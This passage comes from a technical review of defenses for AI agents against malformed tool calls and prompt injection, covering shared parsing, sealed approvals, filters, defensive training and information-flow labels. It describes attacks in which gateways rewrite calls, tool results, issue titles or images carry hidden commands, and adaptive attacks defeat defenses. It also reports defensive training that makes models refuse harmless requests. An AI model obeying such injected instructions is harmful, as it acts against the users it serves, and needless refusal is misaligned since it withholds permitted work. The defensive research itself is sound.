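2. Parse it. Reject it if its meaning depends on the parser, as it does with a repeated name, two names that differ only in letter case, or a number that changes when a program writes it out and reads it back.
3. If the schema marks an argument as JSON text, parse that text too, by the same rules.
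4. Keep only the fields that the approved schema declares, at every level of nesting, and fill in missing defaults.
5. Check the types and allowed values, and build a typed object.
6. Give the object to the guard. If the guard approves, give the same object to the executor and write it to the log.

Step 5 is ordinary schema validation, which their test version left out.

Suppose the model calls a weather tool for Paris and omits `unit`, which defaults to celsius. After step 4 the object contains both the city and the unit, so the guard, the executor and the log all receive celsius. The executor can't fill in a different default, because it never receives a call without `unit`.

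With a shared parse, the guard and the executor would work from the same values even without the rejections in step 2. If the parser kept the last copy of a repeated `location`, the guard would check that copy and the executor would use it. Rejection still helps because a program earlier on the path, such as one in front of Envoy AI Gateway, may have checked the other copy.

Step 4 is a kind of stripping. It avoids the joining problem of text filters, but it can still silently damage a call, for example by dropping the `days` field from a request for a three-day forecast. Rejecting the call is usually better. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also tested rejection, on calls where a malicious tool server had added a field to collect the user's data. With a closed schema, the guard denied all 207 calls with the added field.

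If the guard is a person, the text on the approval screen should also come from the parsed object. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that works this way. It turns each call into a fixed description, writes the approval card from that description, has the user's phone sign a digest (a short fingerprint) of the description, and runs only the stored description. In one of their tests, an agent described an email truthfully but didn't mention that a hidden copy would go to a stranger. All 15 language models tested as approvers accepted the email when shown the agent's description and rejected it when shown the gateway's card.

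With the card, these models caught 98% of all the attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a busy person would notice the hidden copy.

### Sending the call over a network

If the executor runs in another process, the guard has to send it the approved object as bytes, which the executor then parses. This second parse is safe only if the bytes can be read in only one way. The guard should therefore write the object in a canonical form, the one agreed way to write a given piece of data as bytes.

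Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), define such a form. It accepts only I-JSON data, which excludes repeated names and lone surrogates. A program that writes JCS then follows these rules:

- It puts no spaces between the parts.
- It sorts the names in every object, including nested ones, and leaves lists in their original order.
- It writes each character as itself unless JSON requires an escape.
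- It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so `4.50` becomes `4.5` and `1E30` becomes `1e+30`.

With its ID and tool name, the Paris call becomes:

```json
{"arguments":{"location":"Paris","unit":"celsius"},"id":"call_17","name":"get_weather"}
```

Every correct implementation produces exactly these bytes, whatever order or spacing the model used.

JCS has a few pitfalls. It sorts names by their 16-bit units, so an emoji, which takes two units, can come before a character with a lower number. A program that sorts by character number would produce different bytes. Unicode can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and JCS leaves either form unchanged, so two place names that look identical can have different canonical forms. Long order numbers must be sent as strings, as in I-JSON.

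Like I-JSON, a canonical form allows both `unit` and `Unit` in one object, so the guard must reject or drop the undeclared name before it writes the bytes.

The guard then seals the call with a code computed from the message and a key it shares with the executor, much as Vercel's signed approvals do. The executor checks this code before parsing, runs the call only under the ID in the seal, and seals the result with the same ID. The software around the model discards any result whose seal doesn't match a call. Someone on the network who changes celsius to fahrenheit can't produce a valid seal, and the approval of `call_17` can't authorize `call_18`.

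The JCS specification orders these steps differently. Rundgren and colleagues tell programs to parse and validate a message before verifying its signature, because in their design the signature is a field inside the JSON. A seal outside the message lets the executor reject bytes from an unknown sender without parsing them.

A seal doesn't stop someone from sending the same sealed call twice. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz limit this with a time window, but the executor must also keep a record of the calls it has already run. *Agenra* (2026), which presents an authorization language for agents, makes each approval valid for one use, and a failed tool call still uses it up. This prevents a payment from going out twice after an unclear error, but a person may have to approve again after a harmless one.

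The seal also starts too late to protect the path from the provider to the guard. A hostile gateway can rewrite the call before the first parse, and the guard will check the rewritten call. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes a signature made on the provider's side. It covers a canonical form of the tool calls (their order, IDs, names and arguments) and the reason the model stopped. A gateway can change the spacing without breaking the signature, and harmless reformatting caused no false rejections in the tests. Agents that run code from the free text of a response would need the signature to cover that text too.

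### Five defenses against an attacker who knows them

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared the shared parse with four alternatives:

- The guard validates the arguments strictly against the schema.
- The provider's strict mode makes the model's output fit the schema.
- The guard parses the bytes with two parsers and rejects the call if they disagree.
- The guard parses once and then forwards the original bytes.

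In each test, the attacker knew the defense and used the inputs most likely to defeat it. The table shows how many inputs got past each defense. The last column covers a separate test of 7,412 inputs that combined changes to names, values and numbers. A dash means no count was reported.

| Defense | Repeated field (6 inputs) | Disguised field name (2 inputs) | Escaped word (1 input) | Combined changes (7,412 inputs) |
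|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Strict validation | 6 | 2 | 1 | 352 |
| Two Python parses compared | 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Python compared with an old Go library | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One parse at the guard, original bytes forwarded | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three counts in the last column were measured with a guard that keeps the first copy of a repeated field and a Python executor that keeps the last. With no defense, the attacker's action ran on 361 inputs.

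Strict validation stopped only nine of these, presumably because those nine also broke a rule in the schema. The validator checks the object that the guard's parser built, which looks normal, but the executor then builds a different object from the same bytes.

Forwarding the original bytes stopped none, for the same reason. The guard parses the message carefully once, but the executor never receives the result. A gateway that inspects calls and passes them on unchanged works this way, so this result should worry operators most.

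Comparing two parsers catches an ambiguous input only if those two parsers read it differently. A Python parser set to keep the first copy of a repeated field disagrees with one set to keep the last, so the guard rejected inputs with repeated fields. Both treat a disguised name as a separate field, so comparing them missed the executor's different reading. The old Go library read the disguised name as the executor did, so comparing it with Python exposed the problem. No pair of parsers caught the escaped word, because the program that misread it was a filter that searched the raw text without parsing it.

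The table omits provider strict mode because it constrains only what the model writes, and these inputs represent bytes that a gateway writes afterwards.

The shared parse stopped every input on six combinations of guard and executor. It works against the escaped word because a filter that needs text reads the parsed call's text, where the word appears in plain letters. It also blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls from commercial models and filled in the default that 200 of them had left out.

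A result of zero is less surprising than it looks, since a single parse leaves no second reading for these inputs to exploit. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also removed parts of the design one at a time, and those tests show which parts do the work:

| Part removed | Inputs | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | the 7,412 inputs | 48, with the old Go library |
| Dropping them below the top level | the same inputs, nested | 48, with the old Go library |
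| Parsing JSON text inside strings | the same inputs, inside a string | 100 to 148, with Go parsers |
| Parsing JSON text inside strings | 154 strings that models had copied from a document | all 154 |
| The seal | repeated fields and escapes added in transit, 7 of each | all of them, on five of six executors |

The fourth row involves only text that models copied, with nobody altering bytes in transit. None of the ten models tested wrote a repeated or disguised field into the call itself, but most copied one faithfully when a tool took JSON text as an argument. An operator with trustworthy gateways may therefore benefit most from parsing these inner strings.

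The call ID matters when a response contains several calls. In another test, a response contained calls to read one file and delete another, and the guard approved only the read. The guard matched its decisions to calls by position, while the executor matched them by ID. When the IDs were altered, the forbidden deletion ran in 10 of 18 trials without the shared parse and in none with it.

The tested version doesn't follow `oneOf` or `anyOf`, so it would presumably drop both fields of a weather tool that accepts either a place name or a station number and declares each only inside its alternative. It parses inner JSON only where the schema marks it. In the survey, 24 tools take inner JSON but mention it only in prose, so operators would have to mark it in the schema by hand. The tested version also lets anyone with the sealing key forge a call.

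### An agent language that can grow

The shared parse accepts ordinary JSON and removes the ambiguity from each call. CBCL (Common Business Communication Language), which O'Connor presented in April 2026, replaces JSON with a language designed to avoid that ambiguity. CBCL stays deterministic context-free even when agents add vocabulary at runtime.

A CBCL message is a nested list in round brackets. Eight core message types, such as `ask` and `tell`, come with the language. Agents can add others by defining a dialect, a named set of new message types with a template for turning each one into a core message. In a weather dialect modeled on O'Connor's shipping example, an agent might write:

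```text
(lang weather (forecast "Paris" :unit celsius))
```

The template could turn this into:

```text
(ask @weather-service
  (forecast-request :place "Paris" :unit celsius))
```

The definition of a dialect is itself a CBCL message, so an agent can learn a dialect from another agent without a second parser.

The `lang weather` wrapper keeps the language deterministic. Combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce one that no deterministic stack machine recognizes, because the machine may have to choose a grammar before it has read enough of the message. In CBCL the dialect's name comes first and is unique, so it always determines which grammar the machine uses.

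An agent checks three rules before it installs a dialect:

- No template may refer to itself, either directly or through other templates.
- The dialect must declare resource limits of no more than 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and 1,000 milliseconds of checking.
- It may not redefine a core message type.

The software also expands each message only once and never feeds the result back into the templates. Without these restrictions, a short message could grow until the receiver ran out of memory.

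O'Connor used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove 176 theorems about the design. The main ones show that the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar, and that installing a dialect with a new name keeps the language deterministic context-free. Lean also produces a working parser from the proofs. The proofs don't cover the separate Rust library that most applications would use, so O'Connor tests that library against the proved parser.

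There is little sign of use so far. O'Connor describes five example dialects, for purposes such as farming and email, with 37 message types in total. O'Connor also describes a draft Internet specification and a proof-of-concept connection to the decentralized network Nostr. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since the Rust library handles a simple message in less than 400 nanoseconds.

Because of these restrictions, a template can't add up the lines of an invoice, compute a checksum or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so each application has to do such work itself. CBCL also allows strings of ordinary prose. The parser always keeps instructions separate from data, as O'Connor argues, but the model that reads the string can still treat data as instructions.

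### Turning another agent's prose into fields

Both agents have to adopt CBCL before either benefits. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a language converter that only one agent has to adopt. The converter protects an assistant that deals with outside agents on a user's behalf, for example to book a trip, and lets those agents keep writing prose.

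In one of their examples, a travel agent offers a room at the Marriott Potsdamer Platz in Berlin, praises the spa, and asks for the user's employer and usual budget. A language model first turns the message into fields. Ordinary code then compares each field with a fixed vocabulary and drops whatever doesn't belong. The assistant receives fields like these:

```text
property_name: hotel_1
star_rating: 4
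price_per_night: 145.0
currency: EUR
breakfast_included: yes
budget_confirmation_needed: yes
```

The question about the employer and the praise for the spa are gone because the travel vocabulary has no field for either. Urgent language, flattery and embedded instructions disappear for the same reason, however well an attacker words them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to build the vocabularies. They gave it logs of harmless conversations from two imaginary users in each of three domains (travel, property and insurance) and asked it which kinds of information the agents exchanged. For each kind, the model listed the possible values or, where it couldn't, chose a type such as a number or a date. The resulting vocabularies have between 112 and 217 fields. The researchers left out attack conversations because a log of someone asking for medical records could have led the model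 to create a field for medical records.

The converter allows free text only for names that nobody can list in advance, such as hotel and airline names. It replaces each name with an identifier and keeps the real names in a private table, so even a hotel whose name contains an instruction reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`. When the assistant chooses `hotel_1`, the software puts the real name back. A schema with a `string` field would let the instruction through, but replacing the name also prevents the assistant from using anything it might know about the hotel.

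The full system also has a second filter, which makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, such as by changing a home address to "Paris area". The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5 on travel planning. A security attack is an attempt to manipulate the assistant's actions, and a privacy attack is an attempt to extract the user's data. Coverage is the share of required parts that the finished plan includes.

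| Protection | Successful security attacks | Coverage under security attacks | Successful privacy attacks | Coverage under privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 95.4% | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Converter only | 1.1% | 94.5% | 20.7% | 95.6% |
| Both filters | 3.3% | 97.0% | 7.8% | 95.6% |

With the converter alone, GPT-5's coverage therefore fell by about one percentage point, while its plans received higher ratings. With both filters on, the coverage of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about four points on the travel privacy test, and GPT-5's fell from 96.6% to 91.5% across the three domains. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured these scores during attacks, so some of the improvement in ratings may come from removing the attacker's distractions. The filters could reduce performance more in ordinary conversations.

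The converter drops unknown fields, whereas a strict recognizer would reject the message. Dropping them suits prose from an outside agent, which nearly always contains something the vocabulary lacks. Unlike a text filter, the converter builds its output from known fields instead of passing on whatever remains after deletion.

The checking code guarantees only that the assistant receives fields from the vocabulary with values of the right kind. If the model wrote a price of 145 as 415, the code would accept it because 415 is also a valid number. Their claim that the code catches any mistake the language model makes therefore goes too far.

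### Parsers that come with proofs

Developers don't have to write a reliable recognizer by hand. EverParse generates a parser from a description of a message format. According to Microsoft's paper *EverParse*, the tool also produces proofs that the parser never reads outside the memory it was given and accepts exactly the messages that match the description. After a computer checks the proofs, the tool outputs fast C code.

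According to a presentation published by the IETF, code generated by EverParse checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The developers wrote about 6,000 lines of description, from which EverParse generated 30,000 lines of C.

Most of the work is finding out what the format really is. In a talk for the LangSec community, Ramananandro estimated that Hyper-V's network formats took about one person-year, spent partly on reading documents and code and writing tests. Microsoft researchers are now using AI to help write format descriptions.

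EverParse is made for binary formats, so it doesn't fit JSON directly. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) addresses the same problem for HTTP, another text format, by putting a verified preprocessor in front of EverParse. The paper also writes the access policy into the format, so a request the user isn't allowed to make fails to parse.

Another option is CBOR, a binary format with a data model much like JSON's. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a CBOR library with proofs that each value has only one valid encoding, which makes a separate canonicalization step unnecessary. The library is competitive in speed with ordinary ones. Agents would have to stop using JSON between programs, but all the main tool-call formats still use it.

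### Are stricter messages worth the trouble?

Critics of strict designs worry most about brittleness, because a recognizer that rejects everything unexpected will sometimes reject something useful. The 1,120 calls that passed the shared parse are encouraging, but they came from only four simple tools. The risk is still small for tool calls, because the fields have names and types and the model can correct a rejected call, but it grows as messages become more varied. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their converter to work best where developers can list most of the vocabulary, as in travel, and less well for writing code or open-ended collaboration.

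Formats also change. If the weather service adds a required `days` field, a guard with the old schema will strip it, and the service will reject the call. The malicious server with the additional field failed the same way in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests. The guard can't distinguish that server from a legitimate one that has just been updated, so someone has to review the new schema.

Identifying each schema by its digest makes a change to the schema easy to notice. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) does this for records that several organizations share. Each record refers to its rules by digest, so altered rules count as new ones, and nobody can change the rules for parties already using them. Old records keep their meaning, but people have to adopt each new version deliberately.

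Adoption has been slow. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could measure how tightly an approval was tied to a particular call in eight of them. In four of those eight, something could still change the call after approval. A team can still get most of the benefit without waiting for anyone else. If the guard and the tool run in the same process, the team only has to change its own code. If a different company runs the tool, the guard can still send it the canonical form, which is ordinary JSON that any server can read. Only the seal requires the other company's cooperation, and without the seal, the call could be changed in transit.

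A flaw in a shared parser affects every program that uses its output, but it does less harm than two parsers reading the same message differently. Suppose the shared parser rounds a long order number. The guard then checks whether the user owns the order with the rounded number, and the executor cancels that order. The user may get an error, or the call may cancel the wrong one of their own orders, but it can't cancel someone else's, because the guard checked the same number that the executor used.

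A crash or a memory error is more serious, because it can stop or expose every program that shares the parser. Proved parsers are valuable mainly for this reason. A developer who can't use one can run a second, unrelated parser beside the first and reject any call they parse differently, as long as the executor receives only the first parser's object.

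## What can a valid message still do to a model?

A shared parse ensures that every program reads a tool call the same way. It does much less for the tool's result, which the model ultimately reads. Suppose the weather service adds a sentence to its report asking readers to recommend a certain umbrella shop. The JSON is valid, the ID matches an open call, the tokenizer creates no markers from the text, and the content's definition allows any string. A recognizer can therefore establish that the sentence belongs to the result of the Paris call, but whether the user's answer recommends the shop depends on the model.

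Text in a valid field can still do damage. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which the title of a GitHub issue, a kind of public bug report, led a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares the problem to the American phone network of the 1960s, where anyone could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone. This worked because the network carried its commands on the same line as people's voices. AT&T could block particular tricks, but the general problem lasted until the 1980s, when the company moved the commands to a separate channel. According to the essay, the same fix probably won't work for language models, because they are useful only if data can change what they do, as when an agent has to finish the tasks on a to-do list.

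Valid images can also carry written instructions, which a text filter does not detect. Chen and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B with instructions written on images of documents. An automated attacker with up to 1,600 tries per case succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on its goal.

### Do models go by the marker or the style?

Models learn what role markers mean from examples in which the marker nearly always matches the style of the text. Text after a user marker usually sounds like a person making a request, and text after a tool marker usually looks like data. A model could therefore learn to identify roles by either the marker or the style.

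Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, separated the effect of role markers from the effect of the text inside them. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Since the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only what the markers did to those numbers.

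They then applied the classifier to real conversations, using four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages inside tool markers, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never reached 20%. In a conversation about gardening, one model's own reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" when it had the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with user markers around everything.

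The scores also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, the hidden commands with the lowest "user" scores succeeded 2% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 70%.

Ye and colleagues used a classifier to measure one pattern in the activations of four models. When the style of a text conflicted with its role marker, style usually outweighed the marker in that pattern. They conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is "indistinguishable from being one," but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the model may record the marker somewhere else. Encoding typed markers as ordinary text is still necessary, but it stops only exact forgeries, and an attacker can also imitate the way a user writes.

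### StruQ: a filter and a trained model

Developers can train a model to give the marker more weight. An early and influential attempt, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), combines software that formats the input with a model trained on that format. The application supplies its instruction and the outside data separately, much as in a parameterized database query.

The formatting software marks the sections with five reserved tokens, which replace the hash signs, the words "instruction", "input" and "response", and the colon of an older text format. A filter repeatedly deletes the written forms of these tokens and any double hash signs from the data until none remain. Like other string filters, it damages some ordinary text, such as Markdown subheadings, which start with two or more hash signs. Chen and colleagues added the double hash to the list because attacks that used it in place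 of the reserved token still worked to some extent. One likely reason is that each reserved token began training with the same internal representation as the text it replaced.

Each training example has an instruction p, some data d and a good response r. Chen and colleagues left half the examples unchanged. To a quarter, they added the instruction and data from another example, so that the input became:

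```text
instruction: p1
data:        d1 + p2 + d2
response:    r1
```

The last quarter also had invented section markers and a fake response before the second instruction. Examples without data stayed as they were.

Suppose the prompt is "Translate into French" and the data is "The museum opens at nine", with the instruction "Name three rivers" added after it. StruQ treats a translation of only the museum sentence as the correct response, so it trains the model to ignore the added instruction completely, which amounts to stripping it inside the model. A human translator would translate both sentences, since both are in the text.

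Training with StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks on two small models from up to 96% to 2% or less. Attacks that a program optimized for each example succeeded more often. The strongest, which needed access to the model's internals, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other, down from 97% and 99%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

### Later training and adaptive tests

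Later methods train a model on pairs of responses, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the injected instruction, and teach it to prefer the first. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with instructions planted in the data. Training reduced the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2%.

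Fixed attacks are a weak test, because a real attacker can study a defense and revise an attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses this way, including prompts, trained models and detectors. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. StruQ failed in every case they tried, and the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. In a contest, more than 500 participants together defeated every defense in every scenario they were given.

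Some of StruQ's developers responded to these results with SecPO in October 2026. Chen and colleagues changed both the attacks in the training data and the goal of training. To make the attacks stronger, they had another model propose and revise injected instructions, testing up to 240 per example against the current version of the model being trained.

The change of goal takes more explaining. Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the new model close to the old one so that it stays useful. But it makes this comparison on inputs that contain an injection, where the old model often behaves badly. SecPO compares the new model's behavior on the injected input with the old model's behavior on the same input without the injection:

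```text
m = b × [log p(good | injected) - log q(good | clean)]
  - b × [log p(bad | injected)  - log q(bad | clean)]
loss = -log(1 / (1 + e^(-m)))
```

Here p is the new model's probability for a response, q is the old model's, and b is a constant (0.1 in the experiments). Meta-SecAlign's formula has "injected" where SecPO's has "clean". SecPO pushes hardest on examples where the injection would have shifted the old model most toward the bad response.

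The ideal model in this scheme responds as if the injection weren't there. That response is easy to define in training, where the software inserted the injection and its exact location is known, but in use the model has to recognize an injection without that information.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B. DTaP is a larger benchmark of agent tasks with strong but fixed attacks.

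| Test | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Text written on images, up to 1,600 tries | 80–100% | 77–100% | 0% |

SecPO did not noticeably reduce usefulness across nine benchmarks. It also protected against text in images, which is surprising because the training used only text. The 8.8% figure is rough because it comes from seven successes in 80 cases, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

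SecPO's result is also some evidence against Ye and colleagues' view that current defenses only memorize known attacks, because the test attacks came from methods that SecPO's training did not use. Applying Ye and colleagues' classifier to SecPO's published models would show whether training changed how the models represent roles or only how they respond.

Many of the remaining attacks present the unwanted action as part of the user's task. In one DTaP case, a project's README said the tests required an extra piece of code that had nothing to do with the user's request. The model wrote and ran the code, then finished the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

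Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved. They assume that the application tells the model which text is untrusted and that the software keeps each message in its own role. A chat template that lets typed text create markers would break the second assumption.

Defensive training can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this to shortcuts that models learn from some of that training. A model that learns to treat commands in data as attacks may refuse to summarize a recipe because its steps are written as commands.

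### Deleting suspected instructions

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, so some put a filter in front of it. The filter strips sentences that seem to give orders, much as a sanitizer strips forbidden strings, but it selects them by meaning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to read the user's task and the outside data, then rewrite the data without the injected instructions. Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced attack success from more than 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by about 1%. Because the filter works on text, it can protect any model.

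A filter that deleted every command would also delete text the user needs, such as the weekly to-do list in one AgentDojo email. DataFilter therefore removes injections and any commands irrelevant to the user's task. Whether a command is relevant depends on that task. "Call the plumber" is useful when the user asks about the week's chores and irrelevant when they ask who sent the email. DataFilter has to judge relevance and can get it wrong, whereas a filter for AB has an exact rule for what counts as AB.

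Wang and colleagues left out attacks optimized by a program and acknowledge that the most advanced of these attacks defeat all existing defenses. The 2% is therefore comparable to Meta-SecAlign's result on fixed attacks, not to its result in adaptive tests.

*VIGIL* (2026) shows how broad the rules can become. Its filter uses a language model to remove words of obligation such as "must" and "should" from tool descriptions, along with commands, recommendations and prohibitions. Applied literally, these rules would delete warnings an agent ought to read, such as "Never run this on the live database".

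*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) extracts only the data the agent expects, in a known format, so it doesn't have to define what counts as an injection. The language converter does much the same for messages from other agents. This approach works better for simple values, such as a temperature, than for free text, such as an essay.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a filter with a separate check on where each action is going. The filter uses fixed rules to remove forged role markers and sentences that address the agent about its task. Suppose the agent then tries to email an address that appears in a tool result but not in the user's request. The check normally allows this only if the address came from a field meant for identities, such as an email's sender, and doesn't also appear in free text. This lets the agent reply to someone who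 wrote to the user while stopping it from writing to an address that a stranger put in the body of a message.

If attackers can write only in free-text fields, this lookup rejects any recipient or account they supply that the user didn't name, whatever else they write. Some legitimate tasks need an exception, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules or a second model can override a rejection, but the second model is not allowed to restore a recipient found in text that the filter removed.

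No standard AgentDojo attack redirected an action in tests with three models and four groups of tasks. That result is weak evidence about the filter, because one of its rules matches the benchmark's own attack template. The check on recipients is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. But it doesn't cover what the agent says, so an instruction to recommend an umbrella shop could still work if the filter missed it.

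### Labeling data by source

Information-flow control extends this idea from recipients to everything an agent handles. Software labels each piece of data, carries the label over to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before the agent acts. The software doesn't need to determine whether a sentence is an instruction. For example, it labels an image from a stranger as untrusted regardless of what the image shows.

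Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a system, called FIDES. Its labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES can enforce two main rules:

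- An action with real consequences must come from a trusted context.
- Information may go only to people whom its label allows to read it.

Applied simply, the first rule would stop most useful work, because once a model has read an untrusted email, its whole conversation is untrusted and it can't take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text outside the conversation and showing the main model only a name for it.

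Suppose a user asks the agent to move a picnic if it will rain. The main model receives a name such as `forecast_1` in place of the weather report. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to check whether the report predicts rain, and accepts only yes or no as an answer. Hostile text in the report can change the answer, but it can't add a new recipient or task. The operator still has to decide whether a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source may influence the calendar.

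With the rules on, no real attack succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 152 against a basic agent. This result partly follows from the setup, because Costa and colleagues marked every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
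|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With FIDES, the rules limit the agent much less in three of the four groups, but it still fails many tasks that an unprotected agent can do. Stronger models use the stored text better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

### What the proofs cover

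Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for agents that track labels, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing secret data can't change what the agent writes where outsiders can read it. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input and that the tools label their data correctly. The system also trusts the user, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions.

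The proof doesn't cover what someone can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If an agent emails one clinic after a positive test result and another after a negative one, an observer who sees only the recipient learns the result. The researchers think preventing this completely would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a stronger property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and a program can start a separate conversation with a model or clear the current one. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs have the same probabilities, apart from what someone could learn from a run that never finishes. The same theorem, applied to trust, limits how untrusted inputs can affect trusted results. It covers every program in the language,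 including code a model writes while the agent runs. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, and the program they checked is the one that calls the model.

Researchers also found gaps in CaMeL, an earlier system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels on the program's data. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak for decades, so finding it in a carefully designed system suggests that label tracking is hard to get right without a proof.

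On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its security rules off. Turning the rules on halved CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. A proof about labels doesn't rule out such attacks, because it covers only what the rules forbid. Real programs also need exceptions, so LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, that marks untrusted data as trusted. Each use is visible in the code, and Garby and colleagues prove that `endorse` doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. The programmer must decide whether the data deserves that trust.

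### Labels need correct messages

A label describes the source of a piece of text, and software usually infers it from the structure of the message. FIDES labels user messages as trusted by default. In Anthropic's format, tool results also have the role `user`, so a program that assigned labels by role alone would give the weather service's output the same trusted label as the user's messages. The program also has to check the block type, but that doesn't establish the source if a browser can rewrite the history.

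Labels can also get lost. FIDES keeps them in an extra field beside the data, and a gateway that copies only the fields it knows would drop that field. The effect depends on how the system treats unlabeled data. LLMbda treats a value without a label as trusted and public, which spares programmers from labeling everything but makes a missing label dangerous. Treating unlabeled data from outside as untrusted is a safer default.

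Parser differentials can also lead to wrong labels. Suppose an email record contains two `sender` fields, one with a colleague's address and one with a stranger's. If the labeling program reads the first and the agent reads the second, the agent receives the stranger's address with the colleague's label. Rejecting records with repeated fields prevents this, as does attaching the labels to the same parsed object that the agent uses.
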